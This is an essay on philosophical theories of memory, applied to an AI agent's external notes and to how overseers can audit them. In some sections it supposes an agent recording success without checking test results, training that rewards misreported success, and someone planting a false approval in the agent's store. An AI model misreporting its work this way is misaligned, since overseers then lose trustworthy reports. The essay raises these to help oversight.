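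The case of Smith strongly supports adding a reliability condition but only weakly supports dropping the causal condition, because a theory can require both, as Michaelian did in 2011. To show that the causal condition is unnecessary, he needs a case in which someone reliably represents a past event, retains nothing from it, and clearly remembers it. The case of Felicia at the circus has the first two features, but the two sides disagree about whether she remembers the circus.

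### The corrected car

Sutton and Windhorst find a tension in the causal theory between accuracy and causal history. In their car case, a later correction makes someone's recall more accurate but breaks the causal chain back to the original experience. In a version with invented details, a witness sees a blue car under orange street lights and thinks it is black. The next day, the driver's sister tells her that the car is blue, and from then on the witness pictures a blue car. Her recall is now more accurate, but the colour comes from what the sister told her.

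Suppose a witness misremembers the colour of a car and a trustworthy source corrects her. Simulationists can count her corrected recollection as memory, because a system that absorbs trustworthy corrections is more reliable than one that doesn't. On their view, the correction makes her better at remembering. A causal theorist has to say that her earlier, mistaken picture of the car had a better claim to come from memory. The natural way to soften this is to say that she remembers the car and where it was, but learned its colour from the correction.

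Dividing it up is also safer for an agent's notes. Suppose Dana's message approved deleting backups from before January, the agent wrote "before June", and Priya later corrected the entry. The corrected entry is more accurate, and the agent should use it. But an overseer needs to know that Priya supplied the date, especially if she had her own reasons for wanting an earlier cut-off.

### Can a causal theory allow for construction?

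Constructive causal theories take a middle position, requiring some content to pass from the experience into the recollection but allowing the mind to add more. Michaelian defended one in 2011, before giving up the causal condition, and Robins has defended a broadly similar theory. (Others keep the causal link but deny that the trace carries any content.) Constructive theories face a problem because they must treat a recollection with a tiny contribution from the event as different in kind from one with no contribution, even if the mind produces both in the same way.

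This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the line between a small contribution and none is at least clear, and Michaelian and Robins admit that it is intuitively plausible that the two differ in kind. It is harder to explain how much a tiny contribution matters. If an agent retained from Dana's message only that she was cheerful, its account of the approval would have a causal link to the message but would be no evidence of what she approved.

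Langland-Hassan offers a more thorough repair. He contrasts two pictures of a memory trace. On one, a trace is like a recording of a single event, which the mind stores and replays. On the other, traces are like stage props that the mind reuses in many scenes. A prop of your kitchen may derive from hundreds of evenings there, and it can help you remember any of them. He accepts the second picture but thinks it is compatible with a causal theory.

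The argument relies on an ordinary kind of forgetting. Langland-Hassan made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers doing it. He first made steel-cut oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since. He can picture the first time accurately, because he always follows the same recipe in the same kitchen, but he can't remember it. If the mind stored a separate recording of each event, it would be odd for it to keep adding recordings it could not tell apart.

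The case is awkward for simulationists too. Suppose an exercise log shows that you went for a run 459 days ago, and you have owned the same running shoes for two years. You can use a reliable method to form an accurate picture of yourself tying them that day. A simulationist seems bound to say that you remember tying your shoes then. Langland-Hassan doesn't regard this as a decisive objection, since simulationists already accept some surprising results, but this answer would mean that people hardly ever forget a routine event.

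Langland-Hassan's own explanation is that repetition destroys a belief. After making saag paneer once, he believed that he had made it exactly once, and he still does. That belief came from the event and now helps to produce the recollection, so it supplies the causal link to that particular evening, wherever the props come from. He lost the corresponding belief about oatmeal the second time he made it. The proposal also excludes relearning, in which the belief would come from someone else's testimony. It covers only events that people think happened to them once, so he adds a second kind of causal link for other events.

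An agent's record could work the same way. The agent might use a standard template for every approval, so that nearly all the wording of an entry existed before Dana wrote anything. That would be fine as long as the entry also contained something that came only from her message, such as the message's ID in the chat system.

### De Brigard's change of mind

De Brigard defended a version of simulationism in 2014 and has since concluded that the original theory needs revising. Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw opposed him in a 2025 exchange about it. His two main criticisms concern the construction system and the attempt to do without traces.

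De Brigard argues that the default mode network isn't dedicated to constructing episodes, since it is also active in processes as different as understanding words and addiction. Mice, rats and rabbits have such a network too, although it is doubtful they imagine complex episodes. People with damage to the hippocampus can still imagine some scenes. One patient described the main hall of an imaginary museum, with brass handles on its tall doors and light coming through a glass ceiling. De Brigard suggests that people need the hippocampus mainly to imagine episodes that unfold over time, whereas the museum was more like a still picture.

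To show that traces are needed, De Brigard imagines that he and a friend, Andrea, watch a boat capsize. The next day he remembers it and she doesn't. Since both saw it, something that happened in between must explain the difference. He also cites experiments in which researchers give an animal the drug propranolol just after a memory has become active. The drug can remove what the animal learned in one setting and leave its other memories intact, which is hard to explain unless something in the brain is specific to that experience.

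De Brigard thinks simulationists can accept traces if they understand a trace as the tendency of a network of brain cells to return to roughly the state it was in during the event. The return is imperfect, which explains why people make plausible mistakes. The brain can also use the same mechanism to build episodes that never happened.

Andonovski and Michaelian can answer most of the second criticism. They agree that traces play a part in a great many cases of remembering and deny only that every case needs one. The capsized boat example shows why one person remembers and another doesn't, but not that remembering the boat requires a trace of it. The first criticism is more serious. Andonovski and Michaelian stay neutral about how the construction system works, but they say the theory would be false if no system of the kind it describes supported remembering. If De Brigard is right that there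 is no single system, the second clause of the definition may describe nothing.

### Telling memories from imaginings

If remembering is a kind of imagining, people need some way to tell which of their imaginings to believe. Psychologists call part of the answer source monitoring, which means judging where a representation came from. You may picture a conversation because you had it, dreamed it, or rehearsed it. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more detail than memories of daydreams. Dreams can be detailed too, but they often don't fit with the person's other beliefs. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michaelian thinks that people usually make these judgements quickly and automatically, but sometimes think them through.

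People also have to tell whether they are remembering, planning or idly fantasizing, since the same construction system produces all three. If they couldn't, they could end up with mostly false beliefs about the past even if that system worked perfectly. Simulationists therefore need this kind of monitoring to explain how memory can be a source of knowledge.

In experiments like the shopping-mall study, participants imagine an event in detail and later take the resulting image to come from experience. In Michaelian's explanation, the system that built the image did not malfunction, because participants were only imagining at that stage. Their error came later, when they judged the image's source.

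Rivadulla-Duró doubts that simulationists can explain how people correctly judge whether they are remembering or imagining. According to Michaelian, people have a feeling of remembering when they take an imagined episode to be about themselves, in the past, and actual. But anyone can imagine a past episode about themselves at will. Felicia, for example, can picture how her trip to the circus would have gone if her grandparents had taken her and let her ride the elephant. She doesn't mistake this for a memory, because she doesn't take it to be actual. The account therefore depends on how people decide that an episode is actual, which Rivadulla-Duró argues the theory doesn't explain. Langland-Hassan points out that the causal theory has a similar gap, since a person can have a memory trace without knowing that they are relying on it.

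A language model that reads "Dana approved deleting the old backups" in its memory store has even less evidence of where the entry came from. A guess and a copied message can use exactly the same words, and neither is more vivid than the other. Unless the entry or its history states the source, the model can judge only whether the words are plausible.

### Sorting memory errors

Robins classifies memory errors by asking whether the person retained information from the event and whether the resulting representation is accurate. Michaelian objects that this doesn't distinguish a lucky confabulator from a person who has relearned the truth from a diary, though their errors are different. Both are accurate, and neither has retained anything. He replaces retention with reliability and adds a condition called internality, which a process meets if the person contributes some of the content, whether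 retained or newly generated. Someone who only repeats what a diary says fails this condition. Where a trace is stored doesn't matter.

In the table, "veridical" means true and "falsidical" means false. The examples are about the approval entry.

| Internal? | Reliable? | Accurate? | Michaelian's classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Successful remembering | The agent works out by a sound method that Dana approved, and she did |
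| Yes | Yes | No | Misremembering | The agent uses the same method, but this time Dana refused |
| Yes | No | Yes | Veridical confabulation | The agent guesses that Dana approved and is right |
| Yes | No | No | Falsidical confabulation | The agent guesses that Dana approved and is wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Veridical relearning | The agent copies a careful colleague's note, which is correct |
| No | Yes | No | Falsidical relearning | The agent copies a careful colleague's note, which contains a rare mistake |
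| No | No | Yes | Veridical relearning | The agent copies a careless colleague's note, which happens to be correct |
| No | No | No | Falsidical relearning | The agent copies a careless colleague's note, which is wrong |

A patient known as SD is a human example of falsidical confabulation. After a severe head injury, he said he had won a running race the day before and received a piece of meat, which someone put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. His memory system was combining pieces of real events in a way unlikely to produce the truth.

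The classification helps an overseer tell a bad method from a bad result. A correct guess and a rare mistake by a sound method need different repairs, and an overseer who checked entries only for accuracy would misjudge both. But the first row groups an entry for which the agent relied on Dana's message with one for which it worked out what she had probably said without having seen the message, and an investigator must keep these apart. The boundary between remembering and relearning may not last either, since Langland-Hassan reports that Michaelian now thinks the two should not be distinguished.

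### Which event is it a memory of?

Before anyone can check whether a memory is accurate, something has to determine which event it is about. Causal theorists usually say it is about the event that left the trace. Simulationists can't give that answer for memories that involve no such trace, and because traces mix, it is doubtful even for memories that do.

Michaelian suggested in 2016 that the cue determines which event a memory is about. If someone asks how you got home yesterday, your answer is about yesterday's journey. Openshaw and Michaelian now find this unsatisfactory because some memories come to mind without any cue that picks out an event. A cue about one event can also lead a person to remember another by mistake, which could not happen if the cue always determined the event remembered.

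Simulationists propose that reliability also determines which event a memory is about. A memory is about the event whose features it gets right by more than luck. Given how the mind constructed the memory on that occasion, it would not easily have included a feature if the event had lacked it, and this holds for a general range of the memory's features. Suppose your notes say that you talked to a colleague at the office last year, but you have no memory trace of the conversation left. You may still reconstruct much of it from your knowledge of the building and of how your colleague tends to argue. On this proposal, that reconstruction can count as remembering the conversation.

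The condition has to allow for some mistakes. If Sally remembers last week's dinner with Alice but pictures a blue jumper instead of a green one, she is still remembering that dinner, though inaccurately. If Alice places the dinner in the wrong restaurant or even the wrong city, Openshaw and Michaelian think that her memory may not be about any event, even if her memory system was working properly. They call this empty remembering. They admit that "a general range" of features is imprecise and that the features that matter vary with the situation.

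Routine events are harder for the proposal to handle. Suppose Dana approved deleting old backups on 3 March and again on 10 March, in much the same words, and the agent reconstructs "Dana approved deleting the old backups" from what it knows of her habits. The sentence fits both approvals equally well, and the agent's method is equally reliable for both. If the agent deleted the backups on 5 March, the overseer needs to know whether the sentence is about the earlier approval. The identifier of Dana's first message would settle this, but the agent could hardly have got it except from the message or a copy.

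## Can a store be reliable if its records are not caused by the events?

A guess would almost never produce the identifier of Dana's message, so an entry that contains it very probably derives from the message. In 2020 the philosopher Markus Werning used a more general version of this reasoning to argue, against simulationists, that no process can be reliable about past events without a causal connection to them. If he is right, simulationists can't keep reliability and drop the causal connection.

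This dispute matters to overseers because they can estimate how reliable a store is by checking a sample of its entries, which is usually much less work than tracing every entry to its source. If reliability guaranteed a causal link, a good score on the sample would also show that each entry came from the event it describes.

### From reliability to a cause

Andonovski (2021), in *Causation in memory*, reconstructs Werning's argument using probabilities. For an agent's store, let R stand for the agent's writing a certain entry. Let E stand for the event's having happened as the entry describes it, or closely enough in kind, time and place. The argument then runs as follows:

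1. The store is reliable, so P(E | R), the probability of E given the entry, is above some high threshold.
2. Werning requires this threshold to be higher than P(E), the probability of E before anyone reads the entry. So P(E | R) > P(E).
3. Multiplying both sides by P(R) gives P(E and R) > P(E) × P(R). This means that E and R occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so they are positively correlated.
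4. By a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, two events are correlated only if one causes the other or they have a common cause.
5. The agent writes the entry after the event, so the entry doesn't cause the event.
6. Therefore either the event causes the entry, or something earlier causes both.

Suppose Dana approves half of all requests, and nine in ten of the entries that report an approval are correct. Reading such an entry raises the probability that she approved from 50% to 90%. It would be remarkable if nothing connected the entries to her approvals. Andonovski compares this to someone who keeps winning the lottery. We would suspect that the winner had rigged the draw or found out the numbers beforehand.

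### The common-cause principle

Steps 1 to 3 are definitions and arithmetic, so the argument depends mainly on Reichenbach's principle, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other. According to the principle, they then have an earlier common cause, C, that meets four conditions:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
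- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that once you know whether C happened, learning about A no longer helps you predict B. Reichenbach says that C "screens off" A from B. The two inequalities mean that C makes both A and B more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer, whose mercury often falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and the barometer doesn't affect the weather. If the pressure drops while the barometer is broken, a storm is just as likely as if the mercury had fallen.

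The principle has at least apparent exceptions. Entangled particles in quantum physics seem to violate it. Another apparent exception is a dart that lands at random on a board where a small region lies inside a larger one. Landing in the small region is correlated with landing in the large one, but no earlier cause screens off one from the other. The usual response is that the principle applies only to distinct events, and these two overlap.

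An overseer can meet the same exception. If Dana approves requests by ticking a box in the memory store, the tick is both the approval and the record of it, so the two match perfectly although neither causes the other. But most records are separate from the events they describe, and Andonovski accepts the principle for the sake of argument.

### Perception, common causes and testimony

Werning considers several ways a memory could be causally connected to an event. The ordinary way starts with perception, when an experience leaves a trace that later produces a memory. Werning interprets perception broadly enough to include seeing a distant star through a telescope. For the deployment agent, the equivalent of perception is reading Dana's message.

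A record could also be reliable because it and the event share a common cause. Suppose your doorbell rings and you open the door. Later you remember turning the doorknob, but hearing the bell produced this memory, and your mind filled in the rest. The bell caused both the turning and the memory of it. This doesn't help simulationists much, because the memory still relies on a trace of something you experienced at the time, and Werning already allows people to fill in details around a trace.

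Common causes are more troublesome for an overseer. Suppose that on 100 days out of 1,000, a scheduling program asks Dana to approve a clean-up and sends the agent a copy of the request. The agent never sees her replies, but it writes "Dana approved" whenever a request arrives, and she approves 98 of the 100. The probability that she approved a clean-up is 9.8% on a random day and 98% on a day with an entry. The entries are strongly correlated with her approvals, as Werning's argument requires, but the request is the common cause of both.

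Yet the entries are useless for finding out what Dana replied, because anyone who knows that a request went out can already put the probability of approval at 98%, and the entry doesn't change that. An overseer who wants to know whether she said yes should therefore compare the entry with what happened on other requests, and ignore the days when nobody asked her anything.

Testimony matters most to simulationists, who say that Felicia can remember the circus from her brother's account alone. Werning replies with a dilemma. A vivid account may give the listener a second-hand experience of the event, through which she later remembers it. Her memory then still depends on a causal chain from the event, through the speaker and her experience, to her recollection. Or perhaps nobody can remember an event through someone else's account, in which case Felicia is only imagining the circus. Either way,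 she is not an example of remembering without a causal link.

Álvarez shows that the first option creates a problem for Werning too. If a vivid account can leave the sort of trace that remembering requires, Kent may remember his accident after all, because Gray's retelling could have left one. The common-cause principle requires a causal connection of some kind, and a deviant chain is one. Priya's entry, which she typed in from the agent's own status update, would therefore satisfy the principle.

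Werning also asks whether a memory could be reliable just because it fits with everything else the person believes. He follows the philosopher Erik Olsson, who argued that agreement among memories doesn't make any of them more probable if each is worthless as evidence on its own. So if an agent guessed five entries about the clean-up, an overseer who finds that they agree has no more reason to believe any of them.

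### A causal link without stored content

In Werning's theory, trace minimalism, a memory must still be causally linked to the experience by a trace, but the trace preserves only a fragment of the pattern of brain activity from the experience, too sparse to represent anything by itself. To produce a memory, the brain combines this fragment with regularities learned over a lifetime.

In Werning's example, someone sees a cat chasing a bird. They may later reconstruct the scene correctly, or may reconstruct a cat chasing a butterfly if the surviving fragment fits both. Errors like this are the downside of storing less. A brain that has learned that animals with feathers usually have beaks needn't store the beak separately for every bird. Werning compares remembering to perception. On one influential theory, perception is the brain's prediction of its present surroundings from sparse sensory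 input, and remembering would similarly be a prediction of the past.

Righetti, Fayyaz and colleagues described a neural network that works this way in *From Minimal Traces to Scenarios of the Past* (2025). They made pictures of two-digit numbers by putting handwritten digits side by side, and trained the network only on numbers divisible by three so that it had a rule to learn. For example, if the first digit is 1, the second must be 2, 5 or 8. They left 00, 36 and 72 out of training to test whether the network had learned the rule or only the particular numbers.

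The first part of the network compresses a picture into a set of codes. The program then deletes some of the codes at random, and the rest serve as the memory trace. At recall, a transformer (the type of network that language models use) fills in the missing codes, and a decoder turns the full set back into a picture. A separate program then tries to identify the digits. The researchers counted recall as reliable if this program got a single digit right at least 80% of the time, or both digits at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

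Without the transformer, the program could reliably identify a digit only if no more than 25% of the codes were missing. With it, the program could do so with 62% missing, provided that the number followed the rule. The limit for identifying both digits was 63%. At that point, the trace held about 3% of the information in the original picture, and accuracy without the transformer was about 10%. The network also recalled numbers the researchers had withheld, so it had learned the rule.

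Righetti and colleagues present this as an answer to Michaelian's argument that perhaps none of a memory has to come from the event, since no one can say how much must. Their network does need a definite minimum trace, but that minimum depends on the 80% threshold they chose and on how hard the numbers are to guess. Thirty-four numbers from 00 to 99 are divisible by three, so a network that had learned the rule but had no trace would be right about once in 34 tries. An agent that had learned Dana's habits but had no trace of her reply would be right 98 times in 100. The experiment shows that a sparse trace can be enough for reliable recall, but not that reliable recall always needs a trace.

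It is also uncertain whether the brain works like this. Werning bases his account partly on how cells in the hippocampus replay sequences of activity after an experience. Andonovski and Michaelian object that causal theorists generalise from an unrepresentative set of cases, typically memories of simple stimuli over short periods. They also doubt that reactivating a pattern of brain activity must involve a causal connection to the original experience.

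Overseers can learn from the network's mistakes whatever the answer. When a number broke the rule, accuracy at the 63% limit was about 19% lower, although the trace came from the picture in exactly the same way. Recalled digits also looked more typical than the originals. If an agent stores only "Dana OK'd backups" and a model later expands this into a full account, the account will tend to describe an ordinary approval. Any unusual condition she attached is the detail most likely to disappear, even though her message caused the note.

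### Why a reliable process can still be right by accident

Andonovski mainly objects that Werning's argument doesn't show that every memory has a causal link to its event. Causal theorists usually hold two views that are easy to confuse. The first, which Andonovski calls necessity, is that each memory must be appropriately connected to the person's experience of the remembered event. The second, causal reliability, is that a causal connection between memories and past experiences is the best or only explanation of why memory is generally accurate. The common-cause principle supports causal reliability but doesn't establish necessity.

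This is because the principle concerns types of event. Reichenbach imagined a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they sometimes share tainted food. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. Yet on a night when both are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted. On the other 12% of such nights, they fell ill independently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can't infer from the principle alone what caused the illnesses on a particular night.

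Andonovski constructs a similar case for memory, adding a linking state, such as a memory trace, through which events normally cause records. The probabilities are invented. Here they are as numbers of occasions out of 100:

| | Event happened, link present | Event happened, link absent | No event, link present | No event, link absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record made | 22 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 29 |
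| No record made | 10 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 71 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 3 | 57 | 100 |

The event happens on 40 occasions out of 100. Of the 29 records, 25 are correct, so

P(event | record) = 0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.86.

This is far above 0.40, so records and events are strongly correlated. But the linking state is present in only 22 of the 25 cases in which the record is correct:

P(link | event and record) = 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88.

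In the remaining 12%, the record is true and a reliable system produced it, but the event didn't cause it in the usual way. Changing the numbers could make this group smaller, but Andonovski argues that the correlation can't show the group is empty.

The same table shows why an overseer would still want to look for the link. Of the 24 records with the link, 22 (92%) are correct, compared with only 3 of the 5 without it. An overseer who knows only the overall accuracy of 86% would trust both groups equally.

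Werning's argument therefore threatens only theories that deny causal reliability as well as causal necessity. Andonovski suspects simulationism isn't one of them, since Michaelian often explains accurate details by saying people retained them. But Andonovski leaves the question open, because Michaelian also likens remembering to imagining the future, and future events can't cause what people imagine now.

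Accurate memories that lack a causal link to the event need not be flukes, because people can often reconstruct a routine event from general knowledge. Andonovski cites an experiment in which Mark Steyvers and Pernille Hemmer asked people which objects they would expect in a type of scene, such as an office, and compared the answers with pictures those people had never seen. The first object people named was present 85% of the time. People who had looked at the picture for ten seconds were right about 90% of the time.

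This is impressive, but a guess based only on the type of scene would be the same for every office, so it can be right about most offices without helping anyone tell them apart.

### A thousand passing tests

An agent's record can be highly accurate without being correlated with the events it describes. Suppose an agent runs a software test 1,000 times and writes "tests passed" after every run without reading the result. If the tests pass 950 times, the store is 95% accurate, but it is wrong about all 50 failures. The entry also doesn't change the probability that a run passed, which is 95% with or without it. If E means that a run passed and R means that the agent wrote the entry, P(R) is 1 because the agent writes the entry whatever happens. P(E and R) therefore equals P(E) × P(R), so the entry is not correlated with the result.

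Whether this store counts as reliable depends on the definition. Andonovski follows the epistemologist Alvin Goldman and earlier work by Michaelian in calling a process reliable if it is accurate in well over half of cases. By that standard, the store is very reliable. Werning also requires its accuracy to exceed the probability of a pass before anyone reads the entry, and it doesn't. Andonovski treats the difference as negligible, since the accuracy of a process that is right well over half the time will almost certainly exceed that probability. This is reasonable for most particular events, which are unlikely before we have any evidence of them, but not for an event as common as a passing test.

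A store can be reliable without any causal link to the events if reliability means only a high proportion of correct entries. But "reliable" then also describes a store that nobody could use to find a failure. If a reliable store must also do better than the base rate, the store of an agent that always writes the same report of success is unreliable, and a store that meets the standard needs some causal connection to the events. Simulationists could reply that an agent that always writes the same words isn't constructing a representation of the past at all. That would exclude this agent, but not one that composed a different, plausible report of success after each run.

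A second agent reads the results but sometimes misreports them. It records 48 of the 950 passes as failures and 2 of the 50 failures as passes. It therefore gets 950 entries right, the same 95% accuracy as the first agent. But its store correctly records 48 of the 50 failures, and 99.8% of the passes it records are real. An overseer who had only the accuracy figures would have no reason to prefer the second agent's store.

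### When an error rate isn't enough

A simulationist deciding whether to trust a store will ask for measured error rates, while a causal theorist will ask for evidence about a single record, such as whether an entry came from a particular message. Overseers need both, but for different decisions. Error rates are the right evidence for deciding whether an agent can rely on its own notes in routine work, or which of two memory systems to buy. Successfully tracing one entry to its source wouldn't settle either question.

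The overseer should measure the error rate separately for passes and failures, using a source that doesn't depend on the agent's notes. If an overseer checks 20 random entries from the "tests passed" store, there is a better than one in three chance that all of them are correct, but checking a single failed run would expose the fault. Evidence about a single record has an error rate too, because the log or chat archive that supplies it can be wrong.

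When an event is rare, even a low error rate can't replace evidence about the record. Suppose Dana approves one in 1,000 requests for an emergency deletion of customer data. The agent always records a real approval, but it also records one by mistake for 1% of the other requests. That produces about ten false entries for each true one. The process is right 99% of the time, but an entry reporting an approval is probably false. If an event has happened only once, there may be no error rate to measure.

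People don't choose at random which entries to dispute, so a store's overall accuracy may not hold for the disputed ones. Suppose the agent records that Dana approved all 1,000 of a year's routine requests, but Dana refused 20 of them. The store is 98% accurate. If people later dispute the entries for all 20 refusals and for 10 of the genuine approvals, two-thirds of the disputed entries are false, and an overseer would be wrong to cite the 98% figure in one of these disputes.

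An error rate is weakest as evidence when someone gains from a false entry. Reliability in the simulationist's sense assumes normal conditions, which don't hold when someone is trying to corrupt the store. If Marco, the contractor, wants to hide an unauthorised deletion, he needs only one false approval, for that deletion. Thousands of correct entries about other deletions are hardly any evidence about that one. The agent's own reports can have the same problem. If its developers reward it for passing tests, training may encourage it to report success on runs that failed. An overseer who doubts a report of success needs the test output from that run.

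## Can a store outside the model be the agent's own memory?

Even if an overseer traces an entry back to Dana's message, a causal theorist can still ask whether the entry is the agent's memory or just a document the agent consults. The entry is in a file outside the model, and the strictest versions of the causal theory require a memory trace to be inside whoever is remembering. Martin and Deutscher considered a requirement like this in 1966 and rejected it because of two invented cases.

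### The marked palm and the metal box

They considered a rule that the causal chain from an observation to its later representation must run unbroken inside the person's body. Sutton and Windhorst quote the first counterexample they gave. A student can't remember what he read in a chemistry book, so he burns it into his palm with a hot needle. In the exam, he feels the marks and writes down the right formulae. The chain never leaves his body, yet he doesn't remember what he read.

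The rule also excludes too much. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who represent the past as well as we do while connected to a metal box, but remember nothing, however recent, without it. Each creature receives a factory-made box at birth and gradually develops the ability to remember. Martin and Deutscher say that these creatures do remember, although their memory traces are outside their bodies.

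Sutton and Windhorst explain the difference by how the creatures and the student use the trace. The creatures remember with the box as we remember with our brains, without first questioning or inspecting it. The student has to consult the marks and can give back no more than they supply. On this reading, a trace's relation to the past experience and its role in the remembering matter, but its location doesn't.

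The deployment agent looks more like the student. It searches its files, gets back nine words of text and reads them. It can't add anything about 3 March, because the model's weights kept nothing from that day. An overseer who interviews the agent about the approval can therefore learn only what is in the agent's files.

Unlike the model, a person who is asked a question can remember something they hadn't thought of. Sutton and Windhorst describe an elderly couple trying to name the shows they saw on their honeymoon 50 years earlier. One recalls that John Hanson was in one of them, and the other then remembers the title, *Desert Song*. Both had kept something from the trip, whereas the model has nothing of its own to add to the note.

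But this comparison treats the model as the agent and the store as something separate. An agent is more than its model, and its files may be as much a part of it as the model is. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) locates an agent's autobiographical memory mainly in external memory and the current context, and points out that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes. If the company switches to a newer model in April, the new model can carry on from the old notes, and the store is then the only part of the agent that existed on 3 March.

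With a better memory, the student could have remembered the formulae unaided, but a model whose weights don't change can't retain new information that way. Its instructions, current observations and notes all reach it as input, so reading a note doesn't prove that the model is looking something up rather than remembering it.

How the developer connects the store to the model matters. If the model has to decide to open a file, it is doing much what the student does. If the harness puts the notes into every prompt before the model starts, this is closer to the metal box. Saved intermediate computations are closer still, because the model continues from an earlier state instead of reading a description of it. But an overseer should be wary of going too far in this direction, because people can't easily read a saved computation the way they can read a note.

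*Memory in the Loop* (2026) argues that a store inside the agent's own process can be part of its working memory if the loop is set up to consult it, while a store across a network remains an external tool. The distinction is based on speed, since the first responds in about 100 microseconds and the second in about 110 milliseconds, or 1,100 times as long. Speed does affect how often an agent can practically check its notes, but an agent that checks them faster is still reading them rather than remembering.

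### Otto's notebook

The standard behind that proposal comes from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argued that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind, and their main example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, lists the four features that they thought made the notebook count:

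1. Otto always has access to it.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. The information is there because he accepted it at some time in the past.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary. An agent's store may have only some of these features. If the approval is on line 230 of an index file and the harness loads only the first 200, the agent can't access it directly. If Priya typed the approval in, the agent never accepted it beforehand.

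The third feature should worry an overseer. An agent that automatically believes its notes resembles Otto more closely than one that checks them, but it is also easier to deceive, because anyone who can write to the store can decide what the agent believes about its past.

Michaelian objects that human memory itself has only one of these features, constant access. At any given moment, people can't reach much of what they have stored. They often reject what comes to mind because it seems wrong, and they store information because it is relevant, whether or not they believe it. He then tries a looser list, which requires that the person can reach some of the information, decides whether to accept it, and stores things according to their relevance. Otto's notebook passes this test too, but Michaelian thinks both lists omit the most important fact about human memory, that it constructs what people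 remember.

### Preserving and constructing

In Michaelian's view, the function of human memory is to produce useful representations, including ones of the future and of situations that may never arise. Human memory keeps information from the past as raw material for these representations, whereas people design notebooks to keep information unchanged. He concludes that human memory and notebooks don't belong to the same natural kind, and that denying that external memory is memory is no more paradoxical than denying that fool's gold is gold.

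He restricts this conclusion to existing external memories, since someone could build one that works more like a brain. He also allows that Clark and Chalmers could be right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, even if it does a job other than remembering.

The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a related objection, that psychologists have found very specific features of human memory which a person using a notebook is unlikely to show. Sutton and Windhorst answer that Martin and Deutscher deliberately left such features out of their analysis. On that analysis, the creatures with boxes remember even if their memories work differently from ours, so long as their traces come from the past experience and play the right part in recalling it.

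This seems a good answer to Michaelian as well, at least for a causal theorist. He shows that notebooks and brains have different functions, but we need a theory of memory to decide which function matters. Bernecker allows a memory to lose content but not to gain any, so he would have to say that a faithful copy does better than most people's recollections.

An overseer also wants faithful copies. Michaelian lists the tasks that suit external stores: keeping an exact copy, keeping similar items apart, holding on to things that may never matter, and not forgetting them in the meantime. Suppose Dana wrote that the agent could delete the old backups once it had verified the new copies. Six months later, a colleague who saw the message may recall only that she said yes, and may confuse this approval with three others. A file containing her message would still show that the agent had to verify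 the new copies first.

A store that only preserves entries can be hard for the agent to search. Michaelian points out that Otto will have trouble finding what he needs among outdated entries and unconnected facts. An agent with thousands of notes has the same trouble, so developers have a model summarise and merge them. This makes the store more like human memory by Michaelian's standard, but it may also lose the exact wording that made the store useful to an overseer.

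### Changed input and changed weights

Engineers have their own reasons to deny that a store is memory. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, start from the fact that a model's output depends on its weights, θ, and its context, C. They write the probability of output X given both as P(X | θ, C). A developer can therefore change what an agent does by changing either. Training changes the weights, while saving a note and retrieving it later changes only the context.

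They compare an agent's notes to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps a person only when they consult it, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is always available. An agent that keeps thousands of notes still starts each session with the weights it had on its first day. It may do much better work with the notes, but without them it is no more competent than before.

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the disadvantage of this in tasks where an agent has to combine things it knows in ways it hasn't seen. Suppose the deployment agent's company sorts its data into 100 categories and has a rule that determines how to treat a backup containing any two of them. There are N = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. The agent's store holds n examples, each giving the right treatment for a different pair.

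When the agent meets a pair that is in the store, it can copy the answer. For any other pair, the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. The theorem assumes that the model's accuracy on these new pairs has a ceiling, a, which is below 100%. The agent's overall accuracy can then be no higher than

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

To reach a target accuracy t, the store therefore needs

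n ≥ N × (t − a) / (1 − a).

If the ceiling is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs examples of at least 3,713 of the 4,950 pairs. With 200 categories, there are 19,900 pairs and the store needs examples of at least 14,925, so doubling the categories roughly quadruples the examples needed.

A model that learns the rule through training may need far fewer. The number depends on how complex the rule is, which the theorem measures by a quantity d. Let e = 1 − t be the error rate that the company will accept, and b the chance it will accept of the training falling short. Then a suitable learning method needs a number of examples of the order of

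(d × log(1/e) + log(1/b)) / e.

The number of pairs doesn't appear in this formula. If the rule is simple, the advantage of training grows as the company adds categories.

Whether the theorem implies a disadvantage for the store depends on the ceiling. If the model can infer the rule from a few examples and get 90% of new pairs right, then a is at least as high as t and the theorem implies no disadvantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the assumption to hold mainly for specialised rules that were rare or absent in the model's training data, such as new clinical protocols or a company's legal conventions. They haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing resources, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet made continual training of large models reliable. Since better models infer more from the same examples, a developer would have to measure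 the ceiling again for each new model.

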